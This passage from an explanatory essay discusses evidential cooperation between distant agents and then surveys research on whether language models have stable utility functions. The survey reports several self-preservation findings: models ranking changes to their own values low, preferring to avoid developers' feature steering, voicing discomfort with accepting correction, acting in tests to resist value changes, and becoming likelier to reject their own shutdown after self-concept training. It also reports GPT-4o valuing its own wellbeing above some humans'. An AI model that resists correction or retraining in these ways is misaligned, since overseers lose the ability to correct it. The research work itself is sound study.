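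Oesterheld rejects rescaling each utility function to run from 0 to 1, because it can leave some agents worse off than no compromise. A millionaire who gave a beggar's wishes equal weight might spend half her fortune on them and get little back. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain. He hasn't settled how to measure that gain, but he thinks equalising the spread of utilities is promising. Treutlein gives a counterexample to that approach. One player can give up 1 unit to bring the other 3, while the other is already doing the best she can for both of them. Maximising the sum of the equalised utilities requires the first player to make the sacrifice, although he gets nothing for it.

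Treutlein therefore suggests choosing the outcome first and working out the weights from it. He favours Nash's bargaining solution, under which Alice and Bob each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goal. Alice then gets 11.3 and Bob 3.85. Treutlein thinks that similar agents elsewhere would probably also find this solution, since it follows from a few plausible conditions. This seems optimistic, because Kalai and Smorodinsky's conditions look plausible too, and if Alice used their solution while Bob used Nash's, they would again use different weights. Nash's solution also depends on what happens if bargaining fails, but these agents never bargain. Treutlein adds that Nash's solution sometimes gives a group of agents a reason to leave the general compromise and make a better one among themselves.

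The result also depends on when the agents settle the weights. In an example of Oesterheld's, two agents who can't communicate will each get a button for a machine that is equally likely to make strawberry or vanilla cake. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Each can send itself one cake or send the other 1.2 cakes. Suppose a cake of the less-liked flavour is worth 1. If both decide in advance to send all the cake to whoever likes the flavour more, each has an even chance of getting 2.2 cakes of its favourite, for an average value of 2.2. If they wait until they know the flavour and then send each other cake, the average is 1.8. But the better plan works only if the agent that gets no cake sticks to it, as Bob had to when the robot's cake looked red.

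### New goals or new plans

Vera now behaves as if she wanted more art, but her terminal goal is still to reduce suffering, and promoting art is an instrumental one. Oesterheld says that such an agent in effect switches to a new utility function, but only because this serves the one it already has. He compares the agent to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic to avoid punishment.

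If she learned that nobody else reasoned as she did, she would normally go back to working on suffering. Had she rewritten her utility function, she would go on promoting art. MacIntosh's Ann had to change what she wanted because Ben could see her preferences and responded to them. Vera needs only a policy, and a policy is easier to drop if it turns out to rest on a mistake. (She might still commit herself to ignoring some kinds of news, as the cake agents had to.)

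Her policy is also less generous than the impartiality Pearce had in mind, because it gives weight only to agents whose decisions correlate with hers. Oesterheld notes that this leaves out young children, animals and anyone who would defect against their own copy, although he cares about them. As in Jane and Jill's household, a cow counts only if one of the cooperating agents cares about it. The policy can also serve terrible goals. If Hofstadter's 20 participants were sadists and he rewarded them with hours of torturing someone, superrationality would lead them to cooperate and so produce more torture.

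### Weak correlations

Minds that evolved on different planets, or that engineers built in different ways, may not reason much alike. Oesterheld replies that their number can make up for this. If Vera's cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion agents cooperates by one percentage point, she can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

But larger numbers increase Vera's expected losses as well as her gains. Her choice is also evidence about distant agents who share her values, and when they compromise, they do less for her goal. In Treutlein's model, the help she expects from agents with other values has to outweigh this loss. Suppose there are a billion agents of each kind, and each one who compromises gives up 1 unit by its own values to provide 3 by the others'. If Vera's choice raises the probability of compromise by 1 percentage point for both kinds, she loses 10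 million units and gains 30 million. If it raises the probability by only 0.2 points for those with other values, she still loses 10 million but gains 6 million, so she shouldn't compromise, however many agents there are.

Oesterheld argues that any set of values can be combined with any decision theory. For example, he says Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik both reject purely causal reasoning but want quite different things. He accepts that values and decision theories may be correlated in practice, but doubts that the correlation is strong enough to matter much. Its strength is hard to judge because we have evidence from only one planet.

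The gains also shrink if each side thinks that the other's values are rare. Suppose every agent has one unit to divide between two goals, and spending s on a goal produces √s. The best symmetrical compromise is then:

| Probability that another agent has the other goal | Share each agent spends on the other goal | Gain over no compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

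Treutlein, following Stuart Armstrong, calls this a "double decrease" because each agent gives less and expects fewer others to give. The gains fall more slowly if returns diminish faster. Later work has looked at less symmetrical cases. The Center on Long-Term Risk's reading list, *Overview*, includes the 2023 pieces *Asymmetric ECL* and *Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?* ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the current name for Oesterheld's idea. The centre says the subject is not currently a research priority.

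### Unknown values

Vera can't ask distant agents what they want. Oesterheld suggests that the evolution of minds and cultures offers some clues, and that people could leave the details to wiser successors. He also points out that Vera doesn't know how common her own values are, so her ignorance gives her no reason to favour them.

This is a reply to someone who would ignore all other agents' values on principle, but Vera still knows what she wants in far more detail than what distant agents want. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving out one small part of human values, such as our dislike of boredom, could make a future almost worthless to us. If distant agents' values are as easy to get wrong, Vera may do those agents little good by guessing at their values, even if she gives those values full weight.

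### A contested decision theory

A causal decision theorist has almost no reason to join Vera. Many philosophers take the causal side in Newcomb's problem, which resembles the game against a copy. The player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box. In a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, about 30% of philosophers said they would take both boxes, which is what causal decision theory recommends, and about 20% said they would take only the closed one.

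A common objection to evidential reasoning uses a case of Yudkowsky's, in which a gene causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people chew gum. Gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of gum chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, 8% of chewers die, compared with 11% of non-chewers. Because chewing gum is evidence of having the gene, evidential reasoning seems to require avoiding it, which would be foolish.

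Oesterheld replies that the gene probably works by giving people an urge to chew, so someone who decides by studying these figures learns nothing about her genes from her decision. He also says that some other decision theories recommend both chewing gum and cooperating with a copy, because they treat a shared way of reasoning differently from a shared cause like the gene. So one can reject evidential decision theory and still accept superrationality, though not on purely causal grounds.

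Treutlein mentions a further argument for people who are unsure which decision theory is right. If evidential reasoning is correct, Vera's choice is linked to those of a vast number of agents, so even a small chance that it is correct might justify cooperating. Oesterheld denies that relying on many weak correlations is like giving in to Pascal's mugger. With a billion nearly independent agents, some extra cooperation is almost certain, just as a million draws from a box will almost certainly include some blue balls even if the chance of blue on each draw is only one in a thousand. But this defence doesn't cover uncertainty about which theory is right, because if causal decision theory is right, Vera's choice brings her no help from any of the billion agents.

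## Language models asked about their own values and the worth of others

Vera and the paperclip maker each have a utility function because their inventors gave them one. Nobody writes a utility function into a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train it first to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, then to give helpful and harmless answers. It may still end up choosing between outcomes as if it had a utility function, and researchers have been testing whether it does.

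Evidence about a model's preferences can come from its answers when asked about them or from its behaviour while doing some other task, and the two can disagree. Even if they agree, a single utility function may not describe all the model's choices.

### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They used 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each question asked the model which of two states of the world it would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and put the options in both orders. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them, concentrating on pairs that the model seemed to value about equally.

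They then fitted a utility function to the answers, using a statistical method that treats each outcome's utility as slightly random. If outcome x has an average utility of μₓ and a variance of σₓ², the chance that the language model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the fall in poverty has an average utility of 1 and the kayak 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula then gives Φ(1), so the model should pick the fall in poverty about 84% of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best match the answers, and the researchers check whether these also predict answers that they left out of the fitting. The predictions became steadily more accurate as the language models got larger.

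In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

This method infers the strength of a preference from how reliably the model picks one option, whereas the traveller choosing between Bangkok and Cardiff revealed hers through gambles, and the two measures may not agree. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also offered the models gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each gamble's utility with the average utility of its prizes. The two values were closer in more capable models. The researchers could also predict an outcome's utility fairly well from a large model's internal activity as it processed the outcome's description.

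### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika and colleagues tested how models weigh different groups by varying the number of lives, or years of healthy life, at stake. For each group they fitted a utility curve, U = a ln N + b, where N is that number, and then calculated which numbers had equal utility across groups. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christians'. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright.

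The ranking is probably more trustworthy than the number ten. Suppose the curves for two countries are 0.5 ln N + 1.15 and 0.5 ln N. One life in the first country then has a utility of 1.15, which about ten lives in the second would match. If the gap were 0.8, about five would match it. The fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3, so an error in a curve's height that is fairly small on that scale can double or halve the rate. The rates also don't solve the problem of interpersonal comparison, because they measure each group's weight in GPT-4o's ranking, not how much its members want to live.

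In a preliminary test, the models also gave moderately high utility to outcomes in which AIs like themselves multiplied. But the larger models tended to rank outcomes low if an AI gained power through physical force.

### Order, wording and setting

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" has no option for indifference. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. They averaged the answers over both orders, so that always choosing "A" counted as an even split between the two outcomes, and the fitted utilities then predicted the models' other choices much better. This shows that averaging was sensible, but not that the models were indifferent, because averaging would also remove a habit of picking one letter whenever a question was hard.

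They also varied the wording of the question, the labels on the options, the spelling and punctuation, and the language, using seven in all. In another variation, they put the question after a long extract from a software project. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed.

These variations left the task the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed it by asking five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no setting. They used 50 outcomes and let the models reason before choosing. The broad order was similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings, but an average of 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Choices about animals, human lives and the AI's own survival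 were the least stable, while outcomes such as nuclear war ranked near the bottom in every setting.

Trhlik and colleagues also set the utility of "no change" at zero and compared the ratios between other outcomes' utilities. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. Some pairs varied far more, but a ratio can change a lot when one of the utilities is close to zero, so the median is a better guide than the extremes.

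One explanation is that the models' preferences change with the task. Another is that a model writing a video script picks what it expects the presenter to say. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a model's answer in one setting is weak evidence of what it would choose in another.

The length of a model's answer can also affect the values it expresses. *Utility Engineering* allowed only one-letter answers, while *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared responses of different lengths and found inconsistencies in the values expressed. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt emphasised pleasure rather than usefulness. Similar cues affect human shoppers, who still have preferences, so this kind of variation doesn't prove that an agent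 has none.

### Changing a model's values

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models would prefer to keep their current preferences, as the argument from Gandhi's pill predicts. They measured which of two outcomes a model preferred and by how much, then described a future in which that preference had reversed. They asked the model to compare such futures with other outcomes. Larger models tended more strongly to give low rankings to reversals of their strong preferences.

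This fits the argument for goal preservation, but it is also what we would expect from a model with no attachment to its own values. The strongest preferences include those for less poverty over an asteroid strike, and a future in which an AI prefers the asteroid sounds bad to anyone, whatever their own values. Mazeika and colleagues say that their results don't show present-day models actively resisting changes to their values. They also changed the values of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, without difficulty by training it on the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

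In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared preventing AI self-modification with preventing one death, separately for each of seven world regions. In the school essay setting, it ranked preventing self-modification higher for six of the regions. It did so for two regions in the video script setting and for none in the other settings. Because the ranking changed with the setting, it is hard to tell from these results how much weight the model gives to preventing self-modification.

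Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran a related test for its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. It asked the model what it would like to change about its situation, then had it choose between those changes and doing some good. The model preferred the change to saving a user a few hours of work 83% of the time, but preferred it to sparing someone a minor harm, such as an insult, only 12% of the time. So it mostly put the concern for others that Anthropic had trained into it ahead of its wishes for itself.

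Some of those wishes concerned outside control. Overall, the five models Anthropic compared preferred avoiding "feature steering", in which developers directly alter a model's internal activity, to minor helpfulness 87% of the time. Mythos Preview also chose to have a say in its own training 45 percentage points more often than earlier models did. Both wishes are about who shapes the model, which isn't quite the same as wanting to keep particular values.

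When Anthropic reworded a question or reordered the options, Mythos Preview departed from its usual answer only 8% of the time. But larger changes to the framing had a strong effect on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It put its own wishes above minor helpfulness 47% of the time when the question had no introduction, 80% when the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and 90% with a note that training might lead models to undervalue their own welfare. In June 2026 Anthropic reported welfare results for Mythos 5 similar to those for its previous models.

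Anthropic also showed four Claude models the constitution, the document that sets out the values it wants them to have. According to *Section 7*, an online summary of this part of the Mythos Preview report, Mythos Preview endorsed the document in all 25 of its responses, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16%. All four models expressed the most discomfort with its passages on accepting correction. Mythos Preview also noted in every response that asking a model to judge the document that shaped it is circular. Other self-reports have the same problem. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, thinks that a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, answers questions about its welfare as if Anthropic had trained it on how to answer them.

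Some models have gone beyond answering questions and have acted in tests to avoid having their values changed. An experiment from October 2026 suggests one possible source of such resistance. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to identify themselves with one particular thing, using texts that contained no preferences, intentions or actions. Each model then became more likely to reject an operation that would end the thing it identified with:

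| What the model learned to identify with | Increase in rejections (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A single running instance | 52 |
| Its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) | 45 |
| Its family of models | 27 |
| Its preferences | 24 |
| Its goals | 8 |

In 14 of 20 comparisons, the models became less likely to reject operations on things they hadn't learned to identify with, so they didn't become more protective in general. Omohundro argues that an agent protects its goals because doing so helps achieve them, regardless of what the agent thinks it is. These models' resistance depended on how they had learned to describe themselves, and it grew least in those that identified with their goals. This looks more like playing a role than reasoning about how to achieve a goal, although a model might do both.

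### Better essays for a better cause

An agent that wants something will normally make an effort to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this is true of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with outcomes such as saving people of a given nationality. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4% of the rest, so the models' answers were again very consistent.

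They then gave each model writing tasks, including essays and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its work was the best in a competition. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. Three other language models judged the work without seeing what the sponsor had promised. Zhou and Ackerman made further comparisons to check that the models could write better when they had a reason to.

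| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the first version's work won |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranks high | Promises an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises to fund a harmful cause | Names no sponsor or cause | 40.5% |

Promising the models an outcome they preferred did not reliably change the quality of their work. Urging them to try harder did improve it, so they had not already been doing their best. They also wrote worse when the sponsor would fund a harmful cause, so they were taking the cause into account. The outcomes they ranked low were often good too, such as saving lives in a less favoured country, but this doesn't explain the result, because offering a preferred outcome worked no better than offering none.

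This is strong evidence against treating a model's ranking as a list of things it is trying to bring about. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time when asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, but these replies are still answers to questions about preferences.

Other tests do find that values affect behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that when a task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

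Models can also seem fairly generous in their answers and still act selfishly in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers on tasks designed to measure preferences with their choices in strategic games. The models gave more weight to a partner's payoff in the preference tasks than in the games.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured themselves in word associations, but warned that such associations don't always carry over into decisions. GPT-4o, for example, strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but doesn't systematically favour men when selecting people for them. Eleos AI Research, which assessed Mythos Preview independently, also found that the model was largely consistent about which tasks it preferred, but that among harmless tasks its reports only weakly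 predicted which ones it would choose.

### One function or many values

Nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that its choices will fit a utility function. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that conditions such as transitivity are restrictions that researchers have to test. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various things. If she would pay $40 for a kettle and $25 for a toaster, she should pay $15 to exchange the toaster for the kettle. The models' answers weren't consistent in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them faithfully. However, these were judgements about someone else's preferences, so a model could make them badly and still be consistent in its own choices.

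In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) doubts that values form a single function even in living things. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is using taste as a substitute for natural selection, which would otherwise remove animals that eat poison. Evolution has added many such mechanisms, including pain, hunger, curiosity and social norms. Each responds to a different part of the situation, and Heylighen argues that they never combine into one number. He also thinks a complete utility function is impossible to compute, because the outcomes of real decisions depend on too many interacting variables.

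He thinks language models pick up human values from their training text but have no drive of their own to survive or compete for resources. He calls these values "acquired preferences" rather than inherent values, and concludes that the argument for convergent instrumental goals doesn't apply to these models.

The success of the fitted utilities counts against part of this. With one number per outcome, they predicted over 94% of the choices that Zhou and Ackerman had held back, and the broad ranking in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* stayed the same in every setting tested. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) also cites a 2024 study by Seror, in which models' moral choices were roughly stable, as if an underlying utility function guided them. An agent with many values can also have a utility function. A woman buying a car may care about its price, safety and looks without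 ever adding up a score, but if her choices satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, a utility function still describes them.

Heylighen's point about computation is harder to answer, because ranking 500 short sentences involves far less than ranking every possible outcome for the world. But it doesn't support his conclusion about instrumental goals, because an agent doesn't need a complete utility function to see that losing a goal would make that goal harder to achieve. It also matters little where a preference came from, since models would still resist changes to their values even if they did so only because they had learned to from human writing.

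The shifts between settings seem a more serious problem for the idea of a single utility function. Someone could keep the idea by making the setting part of the outcome, so that preventing a death while writing a school essay and preventing one while writing a news article have separate utilities. Such a function could fit all the answers Trhlik and colleagues collected, but it wouldn't predict a model's choices in an untested setting.
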